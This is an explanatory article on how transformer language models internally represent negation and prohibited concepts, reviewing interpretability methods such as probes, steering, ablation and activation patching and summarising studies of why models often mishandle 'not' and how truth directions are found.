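# How language models internally represent negation and prohibited behaviours

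## What it means for a model to represent something it should deny or avoid

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict how a passage continues. People often want it to understand that something is not the case, or to avoid saying or doing something. A user may mention that a dog is not dangerous, a company may forbid its chatbot to name a competitor, or a developer may train the model to refuse requests for weapons. The model must represent the danger, the competitor or the weapon internally to be able to deny it, avoid it or recognise a request for it. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside neural networks, try to establish what form that representation takes and whether it still influences the model when the output shows no sign of it.

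### Negating, prohibiting and training against

Negating a statement changes the conditions under which it is true, but it does not require the model to avoid the negated word. A sensible continuation of "the dog is not dangerous" may well repeat "dangerous".

A prohibition prompt is an instruction not to mention or think about something. In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) give the example of a model that has to describe a kitchen without mentioning knives. The model may never write "knife" but still drift towards cutting boards and chopping. Success depends on which words the model writes, not on whether its statements are true.

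Training against a behaviour changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its computations. In a common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's answers, and training makes the better-rated kinds of answer more likely. After such training, the model can refuse a request for bomb-making instructions even when the prompt contains no "not" and no prohibition.

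Negation, prohibition and trained refusal are easy to confuse, because the first two both use the word "not" and a refusal looks from outside like obedience to a prohibition. Ramnauth and Scassellati separate negation from prohibition in a footnote, but they also cite research on negation as a reason to expect forbidden concepts to stay active. If "danger" remains strongly present in a model that reads "not dangerous", then "knife" may remain present after "do not mention knives". This hypothesis is reasonable but needs its own test. The inference from negation to trained refusal is even weaker, because harmful requests need not contain the word "not", and a model that misreads it could still refuse them perfectly well.

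### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. This vector is the starting state of the residual stream at that token's position. The model then passes through a stack of layers, often 30 or more, and each layer adds something to the vector. In the notation of *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024), which leaves out some normalisation steps, the update for token *i* at layer *l* is

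hᵢ(l) = hᵢ(l−1) + aᵢ(l) + fᵢ(l)

Here *a* comes from the attention heads, which copy information from earlier positions to the current one. In "not dangerous", only an attention head can carry information about "not" to the position of "dangerous". The term *f* comes from the MLP, which transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, an output step compares the vector at the final position with every token in the vocabulary and gives each token a score, called a logit. The higher a token's logit, the more likely it is to come next.

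Attention heads and MLPs both add their outputs to the residual stream. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) explains that this stream is also the only channel through which components in different layers and positions affect one another. So if later layers are to use what a model represents about a forbidden or negated thing, that information has to be somewhere in the residual stream's vectors. Researchers call these vectors activations, and they often look for a direction, which is a vector in the same space that represents one concept or behaviour.

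### The research tools

To build a linear probe, researchers collect activations from texts with and without some property, then fit a simple classifier to tell the two groups apart. The classifier is usually σ(w·h + b), a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates mapped to a value between 0 and 1. A probe that works on new texts shows that the activations contain information about the property, but not that the model uses it, a limitation that *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) stresses.

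Steering tests whether a representation affects a model's output by changing the model's activations. In *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026) took 150 pairs of sentences that differed only in whether they contained a negation, and averaged the difference in activations across the pairs. They then added or subtracted a multiple of that average while the model translated other sentences. When Gemma-3-12B translated from English, adding it produced negated translations of 99% of the affirmative sentences, and subtracting it removed the negation from 95% of the negated ones. Random directions typically had no effect.

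Directional ablation removes an activation's component along a chosen direction *d*. If *d* has length 1, the researcher replaces the activation *h* with h − (h·d)d, which leaves the components perpendicular to *d* unchanged. If a behaviour then disappears, the model was relying on something along *d*. Researchers have found directions for truth, sentiment and refusal that affect behaviour.

Activation patching, which some papers call causal tracing or interchange intervention, uses two runs of the model on closely matched prompts. The researcher takes an activation from one run, inserts it into the other, and measures how much the output changes. For example, *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) pairs "What is the capital of Spain?" with "What is not the capital of Spain?" and swaps the output of attention along particular paths to find the route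 by which "not" affects the answer.

The logit lens applies the model's output step to an internal vector early, as if no layers remained, to get a list of favoured and disfavoured next words. Since the final residual stream is a sum, the same method works on one component's contribution alone if one holds the scale of the last normalisation step fixed, as Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Language Models Process Negation*. The result is approximate because later layers may still transform what the vector contains.

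A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild an activation as a weighted sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. Its training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises using many dictionary entries at once. The entries are called latents, and many respond to something a person can name. In Gemma-3-4B, Nguyen and colleagues found a single latent that fires strongly on negation words in English, Vietnamese, French and Chinese. But the reconstruction is never exact, and the error can contain part of the effect being studied.

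### Why "not X" might lie near X

According to the distributional hypothesis, which Zellig Harris and J. R. Firth developed in the 1950s, words that occur in similar contexts have related meanings. Systems that learn from text rely on this pattern, but they have trouble with opposites, because people use both "hot" and "cold" to describe soup. *Integrating Distributional Lexical Contrast into Word Embeddings for Antonym-Synonym Distinction* (2016) describes how such systems return both "conventional" and "informal" as words related to "formal". *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues, 2016) lists "west" as the nearest neighbour of "east" in the widely used GloVe word vectors, and both "cheaper" and "inexpensive" among the five nearest to "expensive".

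The other reason is that attention heads and MLPs only add to the residual stream. In the phrase "not dangerous", the stream at "dangerous" starts as that token's vector. Attention can add information from "not", but the original vector stays in the sum unless some component writes a vector that cancels it.

Whole sentences behave the same way. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares a long sentence about grants that "may be available" with a copy in which they "may very well be available". The similarity between their vectors is 0.96, where 1 means that the vectors point in exactly the same direction. Negating one of the two sentences gives a similarity of 0.98. By this measure, reversing the meaning made less difference than adding two words of padding, although any small edit would have little effect on a sentence of over forty words.

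The first tests of what this does to a model's predictions used BERT, a transformer that Google introduced in 2018. BERT fills in a blank anywhere in a sentence using the words on both sides. Allyson Ettinger's *What BERT is not* (2019) tested it on simple statements about categories. For "A robin is a ___", BERT gave the true completion a higher probability than the false one in 100% of items. For "A robin is not a ___", it did so in none, and its two most probable completions were "robin" and "bird". The larger version of BERT did much better on more natural sentences, such as "Most smokers find that quitting isn't very ___", where it preferred the true ending in all of the negated items. Ettinger attributed this to how often such sentences occur in the training text, which fits a model that has learned which words tend to occur together but not a general operation for "not".

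In *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, Kassner and Schütze (2019) tested BERT and two other model families on thousands of factual fill-in questions and their negated versions. The ranking of possible answers was usually almost the same with and without the "not", with correlations mostly above 0.85. "Birds cannot ___" gave "fly", with a slightly higher probability than "Birds can ___" did. As a control, they also swapped the subject of the question, for example Einstein for Newton, and this generally changed the predictions more than adding a negation did.

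They suspected that negated sentences are too rare in ordinary text, but their follow-up suggests that rarity is not the whole explanation. They trained a BERT from scratch on an artificial corpus with as many negative sentences as positive ones. It memorised both kinds (90% accuracy) but mostly failed on unseen ones (20%). When they trained it further to label sentences as true or false, it reached 100% on unseen sentences. This shows that the architecture can easily learn the distinction when the training task requires it, but not that the model already represented the distinction, because the further training changed the model.

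Truong, Baldwin and colleagues (2023) found in *Language models are not naysayers* that the larger models GPT-3 and InstructGPT were still insensitive to negation on several benchmarks. Recent models are far more capable, but they still often repeat the original answer when a question is negated.

### Three meanings of "near"

The claim that a model represents "not X" much as it represents X can mean at least three things. The two activations may have a high cosine similarity, which means the angle between them is small, regardless of their lengths. A probe may separate them poorly. Or the rest of the network may produce about the same next-word scores from either.

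Two activations can have high cosine similarity and still be easy for a linear probe to separate. Suppose the activation for X is (3, 0) and "not" adds (0, 1), so that "not X" is (3, 1). Their cosine similarity is 9/(3√10), or about 0.95, yet a probe that thresholds the second coordinate at 0.5 separates them perfectly. If X is instead (10, 0), the cosine similarity rises to about 0.995 and the probe works equally well.

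The effect on the output depends on what the model reads. Suppose that the score of a word is the dot product of the activation with that word's own output vector:

| | X = (3, 0) | "not X" = (3, 1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Second coordinate, which the probe reads | 0 | 1 |
| Score of a word with output vector (1, 0) | 3 | 3 |
| Score of a word with output vector (1, −4) | 3 | −1 |

If every word had an output vector like (1, 0), the model would answer as though the "not" were missing, even though a probe could detect it without error. With an output vector of (1, −4), the same small difference turns a favoured word into a disfavoured one. In this example, steering X by (0, 1) produces "not X", and ablating the direction (0, 1) turns "not X" back into X.

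The example is too simple because a "not" that adds the same vector to everything carries no information about what is left once X is excluded. Zhou and colleagues think it plausible that the activation for a negated phrase is roughly the sum of "not" and the phrase, but they say a sum cannot explain how a model gets from "an animal that is not an amphibian" to "mammal".

Detecting a forbidden concept inside a model does not show that the concept affects the output. For example, a probe that detects "knife" after the instruction "do not mention knives" shows that the concept can be read from the model's activations. Testing whether it also makes the model more likely to mention chopping boards requires measuring the output or intervening on the representation.

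In real models, a probe can detect antonyms even when cosine similarity barely distinguishes them from synonyms. Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, found that in the middle layers of Llama 3.1 8B the cosine similarities of synonyms, antonyms and unrelated words all converge towards 1. A linear probe on the same model still identified antonym pairs with up to 98% accuracy, although they measured the cosines on bare words and ran the probes on short sentences. They could also shift the probe's classification towards "antonym" by injecting latents from a sparse autoencoder, but they make no claim about how this would affect the words the model produces. Samenko, Tikhonov and Yamshchikov (2020), in *Intuitive Contrasting Map for Antonym Embeddings*, had found a similar pattern in static word vectors. Their classifier separated synonyms from antonyms with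 65 to 73% accuracy using raw vectors whose cosines hardly distinguished them, and with 75 to 88% accuracy after they learned a transformation that brought out the contrast.

The difference between cosine and probe results depends on the material. In *When Cosine Similarity Fails to Reflect Linearly Accessible Structure in Dialogue Models*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) had three chat models hold conversations in 30 personas and tried to identify the persona from the activations. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, probes scored 0.73 to 0.97, while a method based on cosine similarity scored 0.56 to 0.77. Most of that gap disappeared when the task was to identify the sentiment of single sentences.

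A model can also represent a negation with almost no effect on its output. In *Similarity Is Not Logic*, Alshehri, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied CLIP, a model that turns captions and images into vectors and ranks images by their dot product with the caption. CLIP is good at detecting whether an object is in a picture, but it ranked images almost identically for "a X" and "no X" (correlation 0.94). Given "no X", it ranked a picture without the object above a picture with it only 11% of the time. The negation still changed the caption's vector, in a fairly consistent direction across objects. When the researchers amplified the part of the vector that the object's name could not account for, the success rate rose from about 12% to about 66%.

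CLIP has nothing after the dot product that could magnify a small component without help. A language model has many layers after the point where "not" first reaches the word it negates, and any of them can respond strongly to a component that barely changes a cosine. Low cosines can also mislead. The negation directions that Nguyen and colleagues extracted from different languages had cosines between 0.48 and 0.82, yet the English direction alone removed at least 77% of the negations in each of six models on short test sentences in English, French, Vietnamese and Chinese. On longer, more natural sentences, which they tried with three of the models, it removed more than 86%, except with Llama 3.1 8B on Vietnamese, where it removed 65%.

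## How a model computes "not", and why it often fails

To complete "An animal that is not an amphibian is a ___" with "dog" rather than "frog", a language model has to combine "not" with "amphibian". Adding up the separate effects of each word is not enough, because "amphibian" favours words like "frog", while "not" can go with almost any noun and so favours no particular animal. Zhou and colleagues traced how this combination happens in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, two open models with 32 layers each, and compared two explanations.

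One way to compute "not" is suppression, in which the model raises the scores of animals in general, then lowers the scores of amphibians. The other is construction, in which the model builds a vector for "not an amphibian" that combines with "animal" to raise the scores of other animals, such as mammals. Earlier work on model internals had mostly found suppression. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) described attention heads in GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, that lower the score of a word they attend to. In *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, Yan and Jia (2025) asked models for several answers to one question. They found that the models raise the scores of all the answers each time, while attention lowers the scores of those already given. But neither task depends on the word "not".

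### From "not" to "mammal"

Zhou and colleagues wrote 162 questions in four phrasings each, which gave 648 pairs of prompts. Each pair has an affirmative prompt, such as "An animal that is indeed an amphibian is a" (correct answer "frog"), and a negated version (correct answer "dog"). They used base models, which have learned to continue text but have not been trained to follow instructions.

They first collected the residual stream at "amphibian", the Y in "not Y", for both versions of each prompt. They then reduced the vectors to two dimensions and fitted a linear classifier to tell the versions apart. By layer 4, the classifier was almost perfect on held-out prompts, so early attention heads must already have copied something about "not" to "amphibian".

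To find out how this information reaches the last position, where the model predicts the next word, the researchers restricted attention a few layers at a time. They forced the heads at the last position to attend only to their own position and to the first token, where heads tend to attend when they have nothing to copy. These two positions already received 64 to 80% of the attention on average. The restricted heads could not bring in anything from "not an amphibian". In Llama, accuracy on negated prompts dropped sharply when the restriction was applied around layer 14. Activation patching also implicated these middle layers. When the researchers replaced the layers' attention output with the output from the affirmative prompt, the model's preference often flipped back to the affirmative answer.

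They then read the output of these heads with the logit lens. The heads promoted "solid" when Y was "gas", "America" when Y was "in Asia", and "inland" when Y was "located near the ocean". In these examples the heads write a description that the answer should fit, rather than the final answer itself.

MLPs at roughly layers 17 to 25 turn such a description into an answer. With sparse autoencoders, Zhou and colleagues found a latent that promotes "metal" and "silver" after "not gases at room temperature", and another that promotes "Windows" and ".exe" after a request for operating systems that are not open source. The evidence for this last step is thin. Zhou and colleagues inspected about 50 latents for each of about 20 prompts and found only 13 interpretable ones, spread across 8 prompts. For the other prompts, either the latents were uninterpretable or the autoencoder's reconstruction error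 accounted for the whole effect.

A study of a much smaller model also points to middle layers, but its results are hard to interpret. In *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2*, Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues (2026) found that a few heads in layers 4 to 6 of the model's 12 had the largest effect on its response to negation. However, their score counts a word becoming less likely after a negated sentence than after an affirmative one as a failure. "Paris" should become less likely when "The capital of France is ___" changes to "The capital of France is not ___", so their 100% failure rate on capitals could mean that the model handled negation correctly. On a public set of more natural sentences, disabling the same heads moved the average score in the other direction, and only from 0.762 to 0.755.

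### How much of it is construction

To see how common construction is, Zhou and colleagues listed the ten words that attention promoted most at the last position, in each layer from 10 to 18. Another language model then marked any words that expressed "not Y", and found at least one in at least one layer for more than 80% of the prompts. For suppression, they searched the lowest-scoring words for ones related to Y itself, and found some for more than 30% of the prompts. When Y was "Europe", for example, attention lowered the scores of "Europeans" and "european". Both counts peaked at layer 14, and they concluded that the model uses both mechanisms but relies more on construction.

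The two percentages are not directly comparable, because construction was easier to find: anything incompatible with Y counted as a sign of it, while only words close to Y counted as signs of suppression. The annotating model also had ninety chances to find a match per prompt (ten words from each of nine layers), and Zhou and colleagues give no rate for affirmative prompts that would show how many matches arise by chance. They counted prompts rather than measuring how far each mechanism moved the final scores, so a model that pushed "frog" down hard in a third of cases and raised "mammal" slightly in the rest would produce the same numbers. Still, the heads that matter most for negation often promote words for the alternative, which we would not expect from suppression alone.

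### Sensitive to "not" but often wrong

One might expect a model with this machinery to answer negated questions well, but the six base models that Zhou and colleagues tested got only about half of them right. The researchers counted a prompt as right if the correct answer had a higher score than the wrong one. They also measured sensitivity, which is the share of pairs in which adding "not" shifts the scores in the right direction, whether or not the right answer ends up ahead. With invented scores, the difference looks like this:

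| Prompt | "frog" | "dog" | "dog" minus "frog" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An animal that is indeed an amphibian is a | 12 | 6 | −6 |
| An animal that is not an amphibian is a | 10 | 9 | −1 |

Here negation has moved the difference by five points in favour of "dog", so the pair counts towards sensitivity. But "frog" still scores higher, so the model gets the negated prompt wrong.

The real models were sensitive in 95 to 98% of pairs. Sensitivity is an easy standard, because a tiny shift counts as much as a large one. Part of the shift could also come from the word "indeed" in the affirmative prompts, which may itself strengthen "frog". But the shift is not just noise, because when the researchers replaced the answers with random words, 500 times for each model, the average shift was always smaller than with the real answers. When they repeated the test with several acceptable answers per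 prompt instead of one, accuracy on negated prompts rose only to between 53 and 64%.

### The shortcut heads

Something after layer 14 must therefore be pulling the answer back towards "frog". Zhou and colleagues suspected that the cause was attention heads in later layers that respond to the association between "amphibian" and "frog" regardless of the "not". They call these shortcut heads. To test this, they disabled attention at the last position in every layer from a chosen starting layer through the final one, and repeated this for every possible starting layer. The table gives the best result for each model.

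| Model | Affirmative prompts right | Negated prompts right | Pairs that shift the right way | Negated prompts right with late attention disabled | Disabled from layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 | 95.2% | 50.5% | 97.4% | 67.8% | 17 of 32 |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5% | 57.6% | 96.0% | 65.4% | 23 of 28 |
| Qwen3 | 91.8% | 55.7% | 95.2% | 64.2% | 28 of 36 |
| Gemma 2 | 96.5% | 49.7% | 97.5% | 66.1% | 27 of 42 |
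| Mistral 7B | 96.3% | 45.2% | 95.1% | 65.9% | 18 of 32 |
| OLMo 2 | 96.3% | 54.0% | 97.8% | 68.7% | 21 of 32 |

Removing computation improved every model's accuracy on negation by 8 to 21 percentage points and left accuracy on affirmative prompts almost unchanged. In Llama, the attention heads that harm negation are around layer 17, just after the heads that carry the negated description. Disabling attention only in much later layers made little difference.

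These gains are probably somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose the best layer for each model using the same prompts on which they report results. Even with that choice, the models still got about a third of the negated prompts wrong, so shortcut heads explain only part of the failure.

An accuracy near 50% could also mean that the models are guessing. Zhou and colleagues checked this using published versions of OLMo 2 saved at many points during training. Accuracy on negated prompts fell steeply early in training, then rose and levelled off. A model that was only guessing would have stayed near 50%, so the fall means that for a while the model systematically gave the affirmative answer, even though its scores already shifted in the right direction. This fits a model that picks up word associations quickly and only later learns to override some of them. But the researchers did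 not look for the shortcut heads inside the early versions.

### Larger models and harder questions

Yoon and colleagues tested eight instruction-trained models, including two commercial ones. They took questions from six existing datasets on facts, fictional worlds and the contents of images, and negated each in up to four ways: "What is not the capital of India?", "What isn't ...", "What is never ..." and "What is by no means ...". This gave about 105,000 pairs of original and negated questions. For the original questions that a model answered correctly, they counted how often its answer changed when they negated the question.

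Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer in only 28.9% of cases, the lowest rate, and Gemma 3 27B in 62.6%, the highest. GPT-5.6 Luna changed its answer in 48.0% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 60.3%. Larger models did better within the Gemma 3 family, where the rate rose from 39.1% with 4 billion parameters to 47.4% with 12 billion and 62.6% with 27 billion. When a model did change its answer, the new answer was of the same kind, such as another city in place of a city, in 87 to 98% of cases.

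The models were more likely to give the same answer after a question was negated if they had been more confident in the original answer, although the strength of this link varied between models. They also tended to give certain answers to negated questions. For example, a model that tends to say "Paris" when asked what is not the capital of a country will be right about Spain but wrong about France. In 42 of 44 combinations of model and dataset, negating the question changed the answer less often when the original answer was also the one the model tended to give to negated questions.

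### A shared negation signal

To study the internals, Yoon and colleagues focused on Gemma 3 12B, which has 48 layers, and on questions where negation had worked. They patched one attention path at a time and measured how far the model's preference moved back towards the original answer. A score of 0% means the patch had no effect, and 100% means the preference is the same as if the question had not contained "not".

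The direct path from "not" to the last position accounted for only 1.3%. The path from "not" to the words that specify the kind of answer, such as "the capital of", accounted for 15.1%, peaking around layers 8 to 11. The path from those words to the last position accounted for 21.9%, around layers 22 to 25. This agrees well with the route Zhou and colleagues found, in which "not" first reaches the words it applies to, and middle layers then carry the result to the end of the prompt.

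Negation changes the vector at the last position in much the same way whatever the question. The researchers took this vector for each negated question and subtracted the vector for the original question. At layer 22, the differences had an average cosine similarity of 0.853 with their overall mean, even though the answers included cities, people and colours. They call this mean difference the negation signal. A vector so similar across questions cannot contain much information about which alternative to give, so the model must compute that later.

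Subtracting the signal from the last position of a negated prompt restored the original answer in up to 48.6% of cases, compared with about 5% without the subtraction. The same kind of subtraction worked far more often in the translation experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, but there the model only had to leave out a word, whereas here it has to resume retrieving a particular fact.

Removing the signal has much less effect outside the Gemma family. At the layers Yoon and colleagues chose for comparing models, removing it raised the share of original answers from 14 to 40% in Gemma 3 4B, but only from 1 to 12% in Qwen3.5 9B. In Llama 3.1 8B the share barely changed, from 19.6 to 19.7%. Removing the signal earlier, at layer 14, moved Llama's preferences on factual questions about a fifth of the way back toward the original answers, but the model still gave the original answer in only 21% of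 cases.

### How the signal changes the answer

After the signal arrives, some attention heads do less to retrieve the original answer. One head in layer 31 of Gemma 3 12B normally attends to the word that identifies the answer, such as "Spain" in the question about its capital. When negation succeeded, the share of its attention on such words fell from 36.3% to 8.6%. Restoring what this head normally takes from those words moved the model's preference back toward the original answer by only 0.8%, while restoring the full output of the five heads whose attention changed most moved it back by 21.4%, compared with 2.1% for random heads.

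Other heads attend more to the words that specify the kind of answer. For a question about colour, one of them promotes "color", "colour" and "pigment". These heads seem to keep the answer in the right category without choosing a particular answer.

Individual units in the MLPs, called neurons, have more influence on the choice of alternative. When the researchers restored 256 of them to their values on the original question, the preference moved back by 24.7%, compared with 0.1% for random neurons. These neurons tend to favour the same few candidates within a category even when the original answer differs. The alternative gains on the original answer mainly because the neurons suppress the original answer, although the researchers describe the effect as promoting an alternative. When they doubled the change that negation causes in these neurons, the probability of the original answer fell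 by a factor of almost 4,000 (as a geometric average). The probability of the alternative also fell, by a factor of nearly three.

Further evidence for a default comes from a small set of directions that control which answer the model prefers within a category. Yoon and colleagues learned these directions from ordinary questions. They looked for the part of the activation that, when swapped between two prompts, moves the model's preference from, say, "Madrid" towards "Paris". Negation tends to push the activation the same way along these directions whatever the original answer was, and the push favours the answer the model gives most often to negated questions of that kind.

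### Why the correction falls short

When the model wrongly repeats its answer, the same changes occur but are weaker. The head in layer 31 reduces its attention to the identifying word from 38.1% to 17.2%, about twice the level it reaches in successful cases. The researchers doubled the change in the 256 neurons on about 600 questions where Gemma 3 12B had repeated its answer, and the model then repeated it on only 58.6% of them. When they instead removed what the retrieving heads take from the identifying words, the model still repeated its answer on 94.9%. Doing both brought the rate to 57.6%, hardly better than changing the neurons alone.

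It is less clear why confidence matters. Yoon and colleagues measured how much the retrieving heads supported the answer on the original question, and found no more support in failures than in successes in any of the four models they examined. This counts against the obvious explanation, which is that these heads support a confident answer more strongly, so negation has to offset more support.

They also used the diagnosis to train the model. Their method, Adaptive Logit Inversion Training or ALiT, exaggerates the change that negation already makes to the scores and trains the model to produce the exaggerated version. For an original question *x* and its negated version *x*⁻, the target scores are

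target = s(x) + β [s(x⁻) − s(x)], with β ≥ 1

where *s* stands for the scores of all possible next tokens in the untrained model. Suppose that "Madrid" scores 10 and "Paris" 6 on the original question, and that "not" changes these to 8 and 7. The change is −2 for "Madrid" and +1 for "Paris", which is not enough to put "Paris" ahead. ALiT raises β until an alternative leads by as much as the original answer led before, which here is 4 points. This takes a β of 8/3, and gives about 4.7 for "Madrid" and 8.7 for "Paris". A more confident original answer has a larger lead, so it gets a stronger correction.

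The researchers trained Gemma 3 12B this way on one of the six datasets. The share of answers that changed under negation rose from 58.1% to 96.6% on new questions from that dataset and from 46.9% to 85.0% on the other five. The model's average on four general benchmarks fell only from 78.0% to 77.7%. Since the method only enlarges a change the model already makes, its success is good evidence that this change usually points in the right direction before training.

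Other training methods changed the answers about as often but caused other problems. Direct Preference Optimization, which trains a model to prefer one given answer over another, produced a different answer every time on the training dataset's test questions, but only 43% of the new answers were in the right category. Ordinary fine-tuning on sample alternatives kept answers in the right category but made the model give very few different ones. When the original answer was also the model's top answer, fine-tuning reduced how often the answer changed, from 34.2% to 18.8%. ALiT raised this to 40.2% for those questions and to 67.1% for the rest, though the paper does not reconcile these figures with the much higher overall rates.

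Yoon and colleagues blame a weak correction, and they contrast this diagnosis with that of Zhou and colleagues, who blame a competing mechanism. The two diagnoses are closer than this contrast suggests, because the final scores depend on the balance between support for the original answer and the correction against it. Either weakening the support or strengthening the correction can shift that balance. Both interventions helped but left many errors.

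### Built from Y, or a default?

The two studies seem to conflict over where the alternative comes from. The alternative that the model promotes should depend on Y if the model builds "not Y" out of Y, but Y should make little difference if the model defaults to an answer it already tends to produce.

Part of the conflict may come from differences between the questions. Most things that are not gases are solids or liquids, but "not the capital of Spain" covers every city except Madrid, and nothing about Spain makes Paris a better answer than Oslo. A model that can get "solid" from "not a gas" might get only "some other city" from the Spain question, and would then fall back on a favourite answer.

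Research on people has found a similar distinction. In *"I am not guilty" vs "I am innocent"*, Mayo, Schul and Burnstein (2004) had students read a description such as "Tom is not a tidy person" and then judge whether a behaviour fitted it. They compared traits that have a ready opposite, such as tidy, with traits that do not, such as romantic. They concluded that people can encode "not tidy" directly as "messy", but that "not romantic" tends to bring romantic behaviour to mind, with a mental tag that negates it. Models may not work the same way, but the result shows that one reader can process negation differently for different words.

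Another difference is where the excluded item comes from. With "not an amphibian", the category to exclude is in the prompt, but with "What is not the capital of Spain?", the model has to retrieve "Madrid" before it can exclude it. Negation weakens that retrieval, which would explain why Yoon and colleagues found so little sign that the model uses the original answer to choose another one.

Some of the examples of construction could also be defaults. "Inland" after "not located near the ocean" is hard to explain without Y, but "America" after "not in Asia" could be a favourite place name, and "dog" is a good answer to most questions about what kind of animal something is. The annotating model that Zhou and colleagues used would have counted "America" as construction either way. To distinguish construction from a default, one could keep the category fixed and vary Y, for example by asking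 for a city that is not in Asia and then for one that is not in America. If the middle layers promote "America" both times, they are using a default. Yoon and colleagues did something close to this when they compared questions with different original answers in the same category, but those categories mostly lack natural complements.

The detailed evidence for construction also comes from different models than most of the evidence for a default. The former comes from base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and the latter from an instruction-trained Gemma model. Removing the negation signal also had the least effect in Llama. It is plausible that models build an alternative when Y has a natural complement and use a default when it has none, but nobody has yet tested both kinds of question on one model.

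The form of the negation may also matter, because "unlikely" is a single word with its own meaning, while "not likely" requires the model to combine the meanings of two words. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports very different accuracy on the same content depending on whether the negation is a prefix or a separate "not". Zhou and colleagues studied only the separate "not".

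Yoon and colleagues contrast their model with people, who on some accounts first think of the original meaning and then use it to decide what to exclude. The human evidence is mixed. In *Negation mitigates rather than inverts the neural representations of adjectives*, Zuanazzi, Ripollés and colleagues (2024) tracked people's mouse movements as they placed phrases like "not good" on a scale from bad to good. About half a second after the adjective appeared, the cursor moved towards "good". It then turned towards "bad" but stopped short of where people put "bad" itself. Zhou and colleagues cite this study as support for construction, but Zuanazzi and colleagues suggest that negation works by suppression. According to *Grasping the Alternative*, adults in one eye-tracking study looked at the negated object before the right one when they had only two to choose from, but other experiments suggest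 that people do not always need this step. The alternatives people think of also depend on what they expect in the conversation, as well as on similarity to the negated word (*Activation levels of plausible alternatives in conversational negation*), so people may have something like a default.

### Could the model be reading "not" as a mistake?

People rarely ask sincerely what is not the capital of Spain, so a model trained to be helpful might treat the "not" as a slip and answer as if the person had asked for the capital. Yoon and colleagues did not screen out odd questions, because they told the model that checked their dataset to judge whether each question was grammatical and clear, and to ignore whether it sounded natural.

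A reader who allows for mistakes has to consider both how often people mean to ask a question and how often they ask it by accident. Suppose that people ask for the capital of Spain 100,000 times as often as they ask what is not its capital, and that a stray "not" gets into one question in 10,000. Then for every question with an intended "not", there are ten with an accidental one, and "Madrid" is the more helpful answer. The mistake is also more plausible because "not" is one letter away from "now".

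Language models make corrections of this kind. *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?* (2023) gave ChatGPT sentences like "The mother gave the candle the daughter" and asked who received what. For implausible sentences, ChatGPT's answers contradicted the literal meaning 74% of the time. *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models* (2026) found that models were more likely to misread implausible sentences as plausible ones when they had to do arithmetic at the same time.

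This reading could also explain the link with confidence, since a model that strongly predicts the capital of Spain has a clear answer to the question it infers the person meant. The weak negation signals in failed cases are compatible with this reading, because a model that partly discounted the "not" might produce the same weak signals internally.

There are reasons to doubt that most of the failures come from models correcting "not" as a slip. ChatGPT corrected sentences more readily when the supposed mistake was a missing word than when it was an extra one, and a stray "not" is usually an extra word. People don't type "by no means" by accident, so if models were correcting slips, they should repeat themselves less often with that form. Yoon and colleagues didn't report this easy check, since they give only averages over the four forms.

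Models also fail on questions that people do ask. *Syntactic Framing Fragility* (2026) tested 23 models on 14 ethical scenarios, each worded in several ways. Some models endorsed an action 80 to 97% of the time when asked whether the person should not do it. That wording is ambiguous, since "yes" to "Should she not report it?" can mean that she should report it or that she shouldn't. The base models that Zhou and colleagues tested provide clearer evidence. They had not been trained to guess what a user wants, and their prompts included ordinary headings such as "Here is a list of animals that are not amphibians:", but they still scored the wrong answer higher about half the time.

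## Whether a model's internal sense of truth survives negation

A model that wrongly answers "Madrid" when asked what is not the capital of Spain might still represent "Madrid is not the capital of Spain" as false. To find out, researchers look for a truth direction, a direction in the model's activations along which true statements separate from false ones.

The simplest way to find a truth direction is to run the model on many true and false statements and record the residual stream at the last token, the only position that can receive information from the whole sentence. The researcher then subtracts the average activation for the false statements from the average for the true ones to get the direction. To score a new statement, the researcher subtracts the overall mean from its activation and takes the dot product of the result with the direction. A positive score counts as "true". Many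 studies instead fit a linear probe, which also gives a direction.

A direction that separates true statements from false ones may track something correlated with truth instead of truth itself. For example, "Paris is in France" is true and pairs a city and country that often appear together in text, while "Paris is in Italy" is false and its pairing is rarer. A direction that tracked only familiar pairings would classify both correctly. Testing it on "Paris is not in France" would show whether it tracks truth or familiar pairings, because that sentence is false but contains the familiar pairing.

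### The early probes

Burns and colleagues (2022) proposed a method called Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) that needs no labels for which statements are true. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, describe how it works on pairs made of a statement x⁺ and its negation x⁻. A probe gives each one a number *p* between 0 and 1, and training minimises

[1 − p(x⁺) − p(x⁻)]² + [min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))]²

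The first term is small when the two numbers add to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. The second is small when one of them is close to 0, which stops the probe from outputting 0.5 for everything. Burns and colleagues reported accuracies often above 80%. Accuracy was 62.1% on GPT-J, the only model they tested that processes text purely from left to right, as today's chatbots do.

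Other researchers used labelled statements. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained small neural networks on statements about several topics and tested them on a topic they had left out. Marks and Tegmark (2023) looked for linear directions and showed that these carry over to new topics and sentence structures, according to *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026).

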